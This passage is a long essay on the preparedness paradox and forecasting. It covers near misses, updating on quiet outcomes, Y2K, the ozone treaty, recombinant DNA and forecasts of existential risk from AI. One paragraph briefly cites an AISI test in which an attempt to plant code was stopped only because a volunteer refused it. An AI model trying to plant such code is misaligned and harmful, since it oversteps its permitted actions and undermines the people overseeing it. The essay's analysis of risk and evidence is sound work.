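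Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied near misses, in which only luck prevents a disaster. In an experiment they published in 2008, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover when there was a risk of a severe dust storm. Everyone received the same figures for the risk, but people who also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged were more willing to drive on. The earlier escapes would have been some evidence that storms were fairly harmless if the participants hadn't known the figures, but since they did, the escapes gave no new information about the next storm.

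In later experiments on hurricanes, Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found that near misses could make people more cautious if the description emphasized how close the harm had come. So people may be more cautious if they remember the attack on Hugging Face as a warning shot than if they remember it as an incident that engineers contained.

Politicians may have little to gain from prevention. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared American presidential election results with federal spending on natural disasters. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief, but not where it had spent more on preparation. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

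People often cite this as an example of the preparedness paradox, but voters might behave this way without any hindsight bias. Families know when they receive a relief cheque, but few people notice when the county installs larger drains. Voters may also misjudge what prevention costs. In an experiment described in *Preferences for Prevention*, people assumed that expensive disasters were expensive to prevent, even when explicitly told otherwise.

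### How far a quiet outcome should lower belief

The absence of a predicted disaster is some evidence that the danger was never real. The strength of that evidence depends on what people did about the danger.

Suppose someone thinks a warning about some danger has a 50 percent chance of being true. If it is true, disaster is certain unless people take precautions, which work nine times in ten. Of 200 such warnings, 100 would be true and 100 false. If everyone ignored them, all 100 true warnings would be followed by disaster. So if people ignore a warning and no disaster follows, belief in the danger should fall to zero.

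If 100 of 200 warnings are real and people take precautions every time, only 10 of the real dangers cause harm. No harm follows the other 190 warnings, 90 of which were real. When no harm occurs, belief that the warning was real should therefore fall only from 50 percent to about 47 percent. Someone who drops that belief entirely is ignoring the effect of the precautions.

The same sum works for other cases. What matters is the chance of a quiet outcome if the danger is real.

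| What people do | Chance of a quiet outcome if the danger is real | Belief after a quiet outcome, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore a danger that is certain to strike | 0% | 0% |
| Take precautions that work half the time | 50% | 33% |
| Take precautions that work nine times in ten | 90% | 47% |
| Ignore a danger that strikes one time in ten | 90% | 47% |
| Take precautions that always work | 100% | 50% |

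Belief also falls to 47 percent when people ignore a danger that strikes only one time in ten, so a quiet year after neglect may also be weak evidence. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox*, a blog post, describes two hypothetical civilizations, one that deflects asteroids and one that does nothing about them. As long as no asteroid hits, both can think their strategy is working.

Nobody knows exactly how well precautions work. Suppose there is an even chance that they work nine times in ten and an even chance that they are useless. Of the 100 real dangers, 50 then strike because the precautions are useless, and another 5 strike because good precautions fail. That leaves 45 real dangers among 145 quiet outcomes, so belief that the danger was real should fall to 31 percent. The quiet outcome also raises the chance that the precautions work from 50 to about 66 percent.

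A long run of quiet years is stronger evidence against a danger than a single quiet year. If precautions work nine times in ten and each year is an independent test, only about 12 of 100 real dangers would stay quiet for twenty years. Someone who started at even odds that the danger was real should then lower that probability to 12 in 112, or about 11 percent. People who still believe in the danger need a reason to think the precautions are better than they first assumed.

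### When prevention becomes an excuse

Someone who insists that the precautions always work never has to become less confident that the danger is real, however long nothing happens, because they can explain away any failed prediction by crediting the precautions. For example, a village that bangs drums during every eclipse to stop a dragon from swallowing the sun can credit the drums each time the sun returns.

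*Trust is gone AI safety needs individuals*, a LessWrong post that applies the preparedness paradox to AI, says that when humanity avoids a disaster, it is usually because people prepared for it. This gives preparation too much credit, since some feared disasters were never going to happen, and a quiet outcome alone can't show which ones. Pinker counts the Year 2000 computer problem among the false alarms, while a commenter on another LessWrong post, *The hidden asymmetry in personal preparedness*, says the problem was real and people fixed it. The uneventful January of 2000 is consistent with both views. The early alarm about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, could be disputed in a similar way.

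A claim that prevention worked needs evidence other than the absence of a disaster. This evidence can come from what happened in places that took no precautions, or from whether people taking precautions found real faults. The bridge operator in Duluth could keep a log. If he records raising the bridge twice to free a jammed barge while the river was high, the city has good evidence that the danger was real. If he has nothing to record for ten winters, the city should probably reconsider whether it needs him.

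AI companies can keep a similar log of the attempts their safeguards block. The code did no damage in AISI's test because a volunteer refused it, but the attempt to plant it was still evidence of danger. A company that has looked carefully and found neither escapes nor attempts has no grounds to credit its safeguards with preventing either.

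## Past warnings: false alarms or disasters averted

Few precautions leave a clear record of what they prevented, so people usually have to work out afterwards what would have happened without them. The evidence is patchy for the Year 2000 computer problem and much better for the ozone layer, where researchers can model the danger.

### The two missing digits

In the 1960s programmers usually stored a year as two digits, because computer memory was expensive and a punched card had room for only 80 characters. They assumed that their programs would be out of use long before the century ended. Many stayed in use, and any that took 00 to mean 1900 would make errors when comparing or subtracting dates on either side of the start of 2000. For example, such a program would calculate the length of a policy running from 1996 to 2000 as minus 96 years instead of four.

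The Y2K fault caused trouble well before 2000. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, the software engineer Martyn Thomas (2017) describes an insurer that sent renewals running from 1996 to 1900, and a 104-year-old woman who received an invitation in 1992 to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year was stored as "88".

People could fix such errors one at a time, but they feared that thousands of systems would fail on the same night and bring down others that depended on them. Embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and power stations, were a particular worry because engineers often could not fix them without replacing the equipment. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms.

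Nobody knows exactly what the Y2K repairs cost. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, cites a US Commerce Department estimate of about $100 billion for American spending. One consultancy estimated as much as $225 billion. Worldwide estimates range from $300 billion to $500 billion, though Thomas warns that little evidence supports them.

On 1 January 2000 the power stayed on almost everywhere. The Senate committee compiled a long list of failures from news reports and other sources. It could not verify the reports, but nearly all the failures listed were minor. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for a film that its system recorded as a hundred years overdue. The Pentagon could not process data from its spy satellites for two and a half hours, but Thomas attributes this to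 a botched repair rather than the original fault.

The most serious harm on record went undetected for months. At the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, a program that estimated the risk of Down's syndrome in pregnancy miscalculated the mothers' ages. According to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, 150 women at high risk received results that put them at low risk between January and May 2000. Four of them gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, and two others had abortions later than they might have. The staff had noticed the results looked odd but assumed they were seeing a different mix of women.

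### The case for overreaction

The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in newspaper articles in 1999, before the outcome was known, that the Y2K bug might never cause serious problems. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) accepts that the repairs prevented some minor problems, but concludes that most of the money spent specifically on the bug was wasted. He would have repaired the few systems that could not be allowed to stop and left the rest until they broke, a policy he calls "fix on failure".

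His main evidence comes from countries that did much less to prepare than the United States, Britain and Australia. Italy's official Year 2000 body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. Much of Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem. In November 1999 a British advisory body told travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. None of these countries suffered serious disruption.

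Small firms and schools provide a similar comparison within the English-speaking countries. Many had done nothing to prepare, and few had any trouble when they reopened in January. The American government's Year 2000 council replied that firms don't report faults they can fix quickly, and that over 70 percent of companies had already had date problems before the new year without the public noticing. It concluded that firms could fix most such faults without inconveniencing anyone. Quiggin thinks this shows that waiting for failures worked.

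Quiggin also argues that people could have known this by mid-1999. Many organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year, so their computers were calculating with dates in the new century. The consultancy Gartner expected 35 percent of failures to occur in 1999, which implies nearly twice as many in 2000. Quiggin knew of no critical system that had failed in 1999, so his best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was zero.

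That is a little too confident, because by the reasoning behind the rule of three, a year without a failure is compatible with an average of up to three a year, and so with five or six in 2000. Failures triggered by the same midnight would also not be independent. But even with a generous allowance for this, the evidence from 1999 is hard to reconcile with predictions of collapse.

The best evidence for Quiggin's view may be a survey published before the event. In *The Millennium Bug*, the computer scientist Ross Anderson (1999) reported on the systems of Cambridge University, whose 150 or so departments, institutes and colleges resemble small and medium-sized businesses. They run kitchens, treat patients and operate particle accelerators. Staff found plenty of faults and had to replace several alarms and door-entry systems, but none of the faults found by the time of the report would have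 seriously affected the university if they had been ignored until January 2000.

In July 1998 Anderson had told the university that there was perhaps a 5 percent chance of serious national disruption and only a 20 percent chance that the bug would do the economy no measurable damage. He had bought a country house with a well in 1996, partly in case of chaos. He changed his mind after seeing the returns. He published on 11 December 1999, so hindsight can't have influenced him.

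Quiggin argues that the overspending happened because nobody had much reason to argue for less. A manager who recommended waiting would save the firm some money if all went well, but would take the blame, and perhaps face a lawsuit, if anything broke. By recommending that the firm repair everything, the manager could instead credit the repairs when nothing happened. Some officials did urge calm. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* quotes advice from the Australian Treasury that the greatest immediate threat seemed to be a loss of confidence among businesses and consumers.

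### The case for success

Repair teams found faults by setting systems' clocks forward, which is close to a direct test of what would have happened without the repairs. When a Swedish nuclear utility did this in 1998, the reactor's computers could not recognise the date and shut the reactor down. In a similar test at a Chrysler car plant, the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. Thomas also lists a fault that would have disabled Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles, and another on BP's oil platforms that the company thought had justified its whole programme.

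Thomas led the Year 2000 work at the consultancy Deloitte, so he has a reason to think well of it, and these are the most striking cases from a huge number of checks. Results from the food company Kraft give a better idea of how common faults were. Of the 832 industrial controllers Kraft tested, 83 used dates, and about 4 percent of those, or three controllers, had a fault. Kraft still considered all of its controllers critical, because it has to throw food away if it can't be sure the food was cooked properly.

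Engineers who recall Y2K in Columbia Engineering's oral history are mostly certain that the danger was real. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia, says that a great deal of invisible work averted serious trouble. Peter de Jager, whose 1993 article did much to raise the alarm, says that companies spent billions because they tested their systems, hoping to prove him wrong, and found that he was right, not because of a scary essay. The astronomer Clifford Stoll disagrees. He says that computers had been getting dates and times wrong for decades without serious consequences.

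Defenders answer the comparison with Italy by arguing that countries that started late benefited from the work of those that started early. When a supplier corrected a program for American customers, Italian customers could use the corrected version. Automated tools cut the cost of repairing business software from a dollar or two per line to a few cents. The Senate committee adds that multinational companies repaired their own sites abroad, and that many countries turned their clocks back or kept extra staff ready to work by hand.

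Quiggin replies that if the danger lay in vast numbers of separate devices that someone had to check one by one, an American repair could not have protected an Italian lift. He adds that if it was possible to rely on other countries' work, Australia should have done so too. The first reply is strong. The second shows that Australia may have spent unwisely, but not that the danger was imaginary, because countries can't all wait for another to go first.

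*Y2K and Believing in Software Practice*, a column in a computing magazine, guesses that 99 percent of the repair money was well spent, but harshly criticizes the people who forecast disaster. It says some knew nothing about software, while others were consultants who expected programmers to fail because clients called them in only when a project was in trouble. On this view, the fault was real, but the forecasts were wrong because the forecasters underestimated the people fixing it.

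### How much Italy can settle

Italy did some work, though less than the United States. Thomas quotes a comparison that divides each country's spending in 1999 by its number of telephone lines, a rough guide to how many computers it had. The United States spent about $195 per line, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38. The full gap was probably wider, because the Americans had started years earlier. Dividing the Commerce Department's figure of $100 billion by the same 172 million lines gives about $580 per line. Italy may therefore have spent between a sixth and a half as much per line as the United States, and by Quiggin's own account it concentrated on critical systems.

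Italy also had more failures than were apparent on New Year's Day. The Senate committee's list includes failures in courthouses in Naples and Venice, problems in 20 small-town governments, and a court system in Bari that erased its data for 1999. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents to the official international website, though reliable news services had reported many there. But a national power cut is far harder to hide or overlook than small failures are.

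The comparison is therefore most informative about the most frightening predictions, those about embedded chips, which proved to be a false alarm. If the chips had been as dangerous as people feared, Italy and Eastern Europe should have suffered badly, since nobody in America could have replaced their chips for them. In late 1998 experts expected 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips to fail, but after testing they had cut the estimate to 0.001 percent by the last months of 1999.

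Italy's experience is much weaker evidence about the large programs that ran banks, insurers and benefit offices, because no rich country left those alone. The evidence about them has to come from the people who repaired them, and it shows that many of the programs would have gone wrong. It is less clear how much harm this would have done. A reader of Quiggin's blog who had worked on the problem suspected that Australia's welfare system would have crashed or failed to pay large numbers of people, but that fixing it would have taken hours or days.

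Waiting for failures also works only when a failure is obvious, as when a slot machine stops. The Sheffield hospital's faulty screening program kept producing plausible results for more than four months. Waiting also requires enough programmers to be free when things break, and programmers were already scarce in the late 1990s. Quiggin answers that the failures would have been spread over many months, because financial programs use dates at different distances into the past and future.

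The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Looking back after twenty-five years, Quiggin, in *Y2K*, complains that nobody has seriously evaluated the effort and doubts that many people have changed their minds. But he tells the engineers who object in the comments that the repairs were a success for large organisations with date-critical systems. He objects to the instruction to check everything, down to the microwave ovens. It seems most reasonable to conclude that the core of the problem was real and that much of the money went on systems whose repair could safely have waited.

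Governments could have run a fairer test at little cost by leaving a random sample of unimportant systems unrepaired and recording what happened. Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, but Quiggin found that its official account of the results was a 17-page report that made no attempt to compare costs with benefits.

### The world without the Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. CFCs are stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it in another reaction and can then repeat the process, destroying tens of thousands of ozone molecules. In the Montreal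 Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of CFCs, and they later agreed to end it.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty, so researchers simulate it. They first run a computer model of the atmosphere's chemistry and winds with the emissions that actually occurred, to check that it reproduces measured ozone levels. Then they run it again with the emissions they would have expected without the treaty. The difference between the two runs is an estimate of the harm avoided.

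Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues published the best-known simulation of this kind in 2009. They assumed that production of the gases would have grown by 3 percent a year. In their model, the world loses 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065, compared with 1980. By about 2060, the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn has more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer.

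Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues estimated in 2015 that without the Montreal Protocol, the Antarctic ozone hole would have been 40 percent larger by 2013 and a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in the cold winter of 2011. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

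These figures are more reliable than any estimate of what the Year 2000 repairs prevented. Chemists had measured the important reactions in the laboratory. In 1987 research aircraft flew into the Antarctic hole and found that ozone fell sharply where a reactive form of chlorine rose. After production fell, atmospheric chlorine peaked and began to decline, and the ozone hole later showed signs of healing. The theory explains both the damage and the start of the recovery. Investigators of the Year 2000 problem could test one reactor or one car plant, but they had no model of how failures would have spread through an economy.

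Scientists monitoring the air were also able to detect a lapse in compliance. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities acted.

The weakest assumption in the simulations is about how people would have behaved without the treaty. Production might not have grown by 3 percent a year, since the United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and governments would surely have reacted long before two thirds of the ozone had gone. The figure for 2065 depends on nobody ever responding, so it is a poor guide to what the 1987 agreement alone achieved. The estimates for 2011 and 2013 depend less on this assumption because they cover a shorter period.

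The danger also looked less certain at the time than it does now. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences expected CFCs to eventually destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer. By 1984 it had lowered its estimate to between 2 and 4 percent. A reasonable person could have concluded that the scare was fading. The following year, British scientists announced that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, which none of the models had predicted.

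### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a monkey virus to DNA that included genes from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus can cause tumours in hamsters, and other scientists worried that such a combination might escape and spread cancer. Berg held off from putting it into living bacteria. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would put the DNA of animal viruses into them. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

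The pause lasted until February 1975, when more than a hundred scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers, journalists and officials. The scientists agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments thought to be more dangerous. The riskiest permitted experiments needed airlocks and special ventilation, and the bacteria had to be strains too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into detailed rules in 1976. It began to relax them within about three years, and by the early 1980s most routine experiments were exempt.

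No epidemic followed, and people still disagree about why. Brian Gallagher, in Nautilus' *Will Humans Be Able to Control Computers That Are Smarter Than Us?* (2015), writes that the most worried scientists were "conclusively on the wrong side of history". He then credits biologists' continuing care with preventing the disaster those scientists had predicted. It is hard to hold both views about the same experiments, because if the fear was groundless, there was no disaster for the care to prevent.

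The period after the rules were relaxed helps to distinguish a false alarm from an averted disaster. If strict containment had been holding back a serious danger, accidents should have become more common once laboratories gave it up. They did not, even though researchers and drug companies have carried out enormous numbers of these experiments under ordinary conditions, and companies grow altered bacteria in huge tanks to make insulin. This record is much better evidence of safety than the lack of accidents under the strict rules.

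In the late 1970s, American researchers also tested the fear directly by putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into a laboratory strain of *E. coli* and exposing mice to the bacteria. The altered bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. By then many of the people who had called for caution had changed their minds. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard it as a mistake.

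Watson's verdict seems too harsh, because nobody had these results in 1974. The pause delayed some experiments for less than a year, and the strictest rules lasted only a few years more, while researchers found out whether they were needed. These precautions put little burden on research because people could investigate the danger quickly. The good record also applies only to the kinds of experiment that scientists have done. Laboratories still handle dangerous germs under strict rules, and they still make mistakes. Gallagher mentions that forgotten smallpox vials turned up in a cardboard box at a government laboratory in 2014.

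About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the first meeting. Discussion of the anniversary focused more on what the first meeting had left out, including biological weapons and most ethical questions, than on whether the original fear had been right. The agenda also included "mirror" bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules that living things use. In December 2024, 38 scientists had warned against making them because immune systems might fail to recognise them. As in 1974, some of the people giving the warning had hoped to do the work themselves, and there was no past case of the harm they feared.

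### How many alarms were false?

Single cases can't show how often precautions are needless. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried to find out in a chapter of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a 2013 European Environment Agency report. They collected 88 cases in which someone had claimed that governments regulated a danger that was not real. They accepted only four as false alarms: an American swine flu campaign, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and the response to southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease.

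There is strong evidence that the 1976 swine flu warning was a false alarm. Early that year, a new strain of flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. Fearing a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, the government vaccinated more than 40 million people, beginning that October. But the virus had stopped spreading at the base months earlier, and it never spread widely anywhere else, even in countries that vaccinated nobody, so the vaccinations were not what prevented an epidemic. The vaccine caused about one extra case of a paralysing nerve disorder for every 100,000 people who received it, and some of those who developed the disorder died.

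Hansen and Tickner found that in some of the other 84 cases the danger turned out to be real. In others, the science remained unsettled, the government had never imposed any regulation, or regulation had replaced one risk with another. They concluded that fear of false alarms is a poor reason to avoid precautions.

The low count depends a good deal on these definitions. It excludes false warnings that frightened millions of people but led to no regulation. It also excludes warnings that scientists have not yet settled, and some false alarms may stay in that group permanently because it is very hard to prove that a chemical does no harm. Counting all wrong warnings, rather than only those that regulators acted on, would probably give a much higher number.

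Hansen and Tickner upheld four of the 88 claims that a warning had been a false alarm. This does not give the rate of false alarms, which would require a list of all the warnings on which regulators acted. The count also misses false alarms that no critic wrote about. The rest of the agency's report has the opposite bias, because its editors mostly chose cases such as asbestos, where governments ignored early warnings that proved right.

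### The famines of the 1970s

*The Population Bomb* (1968), by the biologist Paul Ehrlich, is the standard example of a warning that failed. It opened by claiming that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and he doubted that India could ever feed itself. A year earlier, William and Paul Paddock had predicted worldwide famine by 1975 and recommended that the United States stop sending food to countries they thought it could not save, including India.

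Famines killed several million people in the 1970s, in places such as Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia, but that was far fewer than Ehrlich expected. The world's food supply grew faster than its population. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970, largely because farmers planted new high-yielding varieties.

The dates don't support crediting Ehrlich's warning with preventing the disaster, because India had begun importing large amounts of the new seed in 1966, two years before his book came out. He had also written that the deaths would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", so preventing them would have proved him wrong. Molina and Rowland, by contrast, had described what would happen if people went on releasing CFCs, so their warning could be right even if a change of course spared the ozone layer. In 2009 Ehrlich and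 his wife Anne, who had worked on the book with him, defended it and argued that it had been too optimistic about the longer term.

Ehrlich also lost a famous bet with the economist Julian Simon. In 1980 he and two colleagues bet that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would rise over the next ten years. All five fell. The lost bet is weaker evidence against him than his failed famine predictions, because metal prices swing widely and he would have won in many other decades.

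Hansen and Tickner's definition does not obviously cover the famine forecasts, because no agency regulated overpopulation as it might a sweetener. Yet fears of overpopulation helped to justify India's sterilisation campaign during the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, when officials sterilised more than eight million people in a single year, many of them under pressure or by force.

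## How well base rates and analogies have predicted

Ehrlich's forecast of famine failed, while Molina and Rowland's warning about the ozone layer held up. But two forecasts can't show which forecasting methods work. To learn that, researchers need many forecasts made by the same method, with known outcomes. They have such records for building projects and political events but not for machines escaping human control. For that risk, they can only check how the same methods, or the same people, do on questions that already have answers.

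### Railways, bridges and a tram

Some of the best evidence for the outside view comes from construction. In 2002 the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues compared the budgets of 258 transport projects with their final costs and found that almost nine in ten went over budget. On average, railways cost 45 percent more than planned, bridges and tunnels 34 percent, and roads 20 percent. The estimates did not improve over the seventy years the projects spanned.

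Flyvbjerg turned this record into a method for setting budgets. A planner ranks past rail projects by the size of their overruns. If half of them overran by no more than 40 percent, adding 40 percent to a new railway's estimated cost gives it an even chance of staying within budget. The planner doesn't have to know why past estimates were too low, because the same correction works whether forecasters were sincerely optimistic, as Kahneman's curriculum team was, or understated costs on purpose to win approval, as Flyvbjerg suspects many promoters do.

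One of the first uses of the method, in 2004, was on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its planners expected to spend about £320 million, including a margin for surprises. Judging by past projects, they would need £400 million for an 80 percent chance of staying within budget. In 2014 the city instead opened a single line made from parts of two planned ones, at a cost of £776 million. The higher estimate was closer but still far too low, although the change of plan makes this only a rough comparison. In a fairer test, Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke (2016) applied several forecasting methods to real projects, and the one based on past projects predicted both cost and duration best.

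### An hour of training

Base rates also seem to help in forecasting political events, which are less alike than railways. Between 2011 and 2015 the American intelligence community sponsored tournaments in which volunteers forecast, for example, whether a leader would still be in office on a given date. The Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock helped lead, randomly assigned some of its volunteers to a training course of less than an hour. The course taught them, among other things, to look for comparison classes and start from base rates.

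Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11 percent better than those of the untrained in each of the four years. Because Brier scores square the gap between forecast and outcome, a 10 percent improvement shrinks the typical gap by only about 5 percent, for example from 40 percentage points to 38. The gain was small, but it took little effort. The experiment can't show how much of it came from base rates, because the course also covered other skills, such as updating on new evidence and learning from past mistakes.

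Railway projects and political forecasting tournaments suit the outside view unusually well. A rail planner can look at many finished lines, and someone forecasting whether a president will lose power by December can count how often presidents do. Most of the tournament questions also closed within a year, so forecasters found out when they were wrong.

### Analogies put to the test

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tested whether using analogies in a more disciplined way would help experts predict how conflicts end. They wrote disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover, and listed several possible decisions for each.

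In a 2007 paper, Green and Armstrong compared two ways of forecasting decisions in conflicts. Experts who simply gave their opinion chose the right decision 32 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for guessing. Other experts were asked to list similar past conflicts, rate how similar each one was, and say which of the possible decisions its outcome matched. An administrator then used the outcome of the most similar case as the forecast, and 46 percent of these forecasts were right. The figure was 60 percent among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

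So analogies can improve a forecast, at least when people have to record how each one ended before they use it. Miller, by contrast, collects only cases that ended badly. The best results came from people with direct experience of a close analogy, and nobody has that for losing control of an advanced AI. Eight conflicts are also too few to establish how well the method works elsewhere.

Role-playing did even better on the same conflicts. When Green had students act out the disputes in assigned roles, 62 percent of their decisions matched what had happened. This method is closer to an inside view and uses no past cases.

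### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, applied the methods of political forecasting tournaments to threats to humanity. From June to October, 169 people took part. According to Williams and the institute, 89 were superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments) and 80 were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and biological threats.

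Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the four stages in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them, and they wrote more than five million words.

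The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward good forecasts, so they used what Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call reciprocal scoring. Forecasters give their own estimates and predict those of other skilled forecasters, and they earn more the closer their predictions are. If everyone expects the others to think carefully and answer honestly, trying to work out the truth is a good way to guess their answers, though a group can agree and still be wrong.

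These were the median forecasts for 2100. For AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that field.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | about 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |
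| Any cause kills over a tenth within five years | 20% | 9% |

The tournament counted a fall to fewer than 5,000 people as extinction. This very strict threshold helps explain why the estimates for nuclear war are so low.

Experts and superforecasters agreed almost exactly on natural extinction, which both groups could estimate from the record of past impacts. The blog Astral Codex Ten found similar agreement on global warming and on how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency, where everyone also had data to extrapolate from. The blog estimated that past centuries imply about a 20 percent chance of a severe natural plague by 2100. Experts said 8 percent and superforecasters 4 percent, which seems a reasonable allowance for better medicine. The agreement suggests that base rates narrow disputes where people accept the same reference class, though it doesn't prove that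 a forecast is right.

Participants had no reference class for AI risk, and four months of argument did not produce one. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side persuaded the other much, even though participants were paid for persuasive arguments. The researchers suspect that participants looked mainly for evidence that confirmed their views, because the forecasts could not be checked for decades. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

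### Whose median?

The experts were not a random sample of people who know about AI. According to comments on the institute's announcement, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long taken AI risk seriously. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been those most interested in existential risk.

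The superforecasters may have known too little about AI. One of them, Peter McCluskey, thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met in the tournament, and he noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise. He was more worried about AI than most of the other superforecasters. They responded with the argument from past technologies, telling him that the internet had done less for economic growth than people had predicted, so forecasts of enormous effects from a new technology tend to be wrong. McCluskey thought this argument persuaded people who had not looked closely at how AI was changing, but he admitted that in 2022 he had little solid evidence to show them.

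Doubts about whether AGI would arrive explain only part of the gap. Rose Hadshar and the institute describe a post-tournament survey in which participants estimated the risk assuming AGI arrives by 2070. The estimate rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent among the superforecasters who replied, and from 2 percent to 6 percent among the AI experts, so the experts' estimate was still six times as high.

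Reciprocal scoring gives only weak support to the lower figures. The fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers put the risk of extinction by AI at 0.088 percent, and the corresponding fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24 percent. But that fifth included only five experts, and the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, which may be easy for a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together.

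The format in which people state a probability may matter as much as who they are. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of the chance of extinction were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than when they answered in percentages. An institute employee, commenting on the announcement, expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or had thought about these risks before. That is plausible, but even an effect a hundredth as large would far exceed the roughly eightfold difference between 3 and 0.38 percent.

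### Thirty-eight answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute reports that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate, and both far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a lot, though apparently not enough to beat the rule that extended the trend.

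This result supports the outside view less strongly than it seems to. Both rules did well while ignoring nearly everything about the case, but many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts more of the same will do well on such questions, and would do equally well in the years just before a disaster.

On AI, both groups had expected too little progress. These are the average probabilities they gave to what actually happened on four tests:

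| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On each test, the experts had given the actual result two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. The four results weren't independent, because the same advances in language models produced them all. Treating them as independent would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but the true figure is probably much closer to the ratio for a single test.

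Experts may have done better here because they knew more about AI. But they also seem to have expected fast technological progress in general, which made their forecasts for climate technology less accurate than the superforecasters'. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. Superforecasters expected about half as much, and the actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes.

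Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no relation to their beliefs about the long run. When the institute divided participants into quarters by accuracy, the most accurate quarter was not consistently more or less worried about extinction than the others. The correlations were close to zero for all the risks. So the first 38 answers don't help us choose between the estimates of 3 percent and 0.38 percent.

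Waiting won't help much either, as Astral Codex Ten points out. If AI has not wiped people out by 2100, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a probability of 99.62 percent and the experts 97 percent. Survival would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1. (Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about scoring forecasts of tiny risks rests on the same difficulty.)

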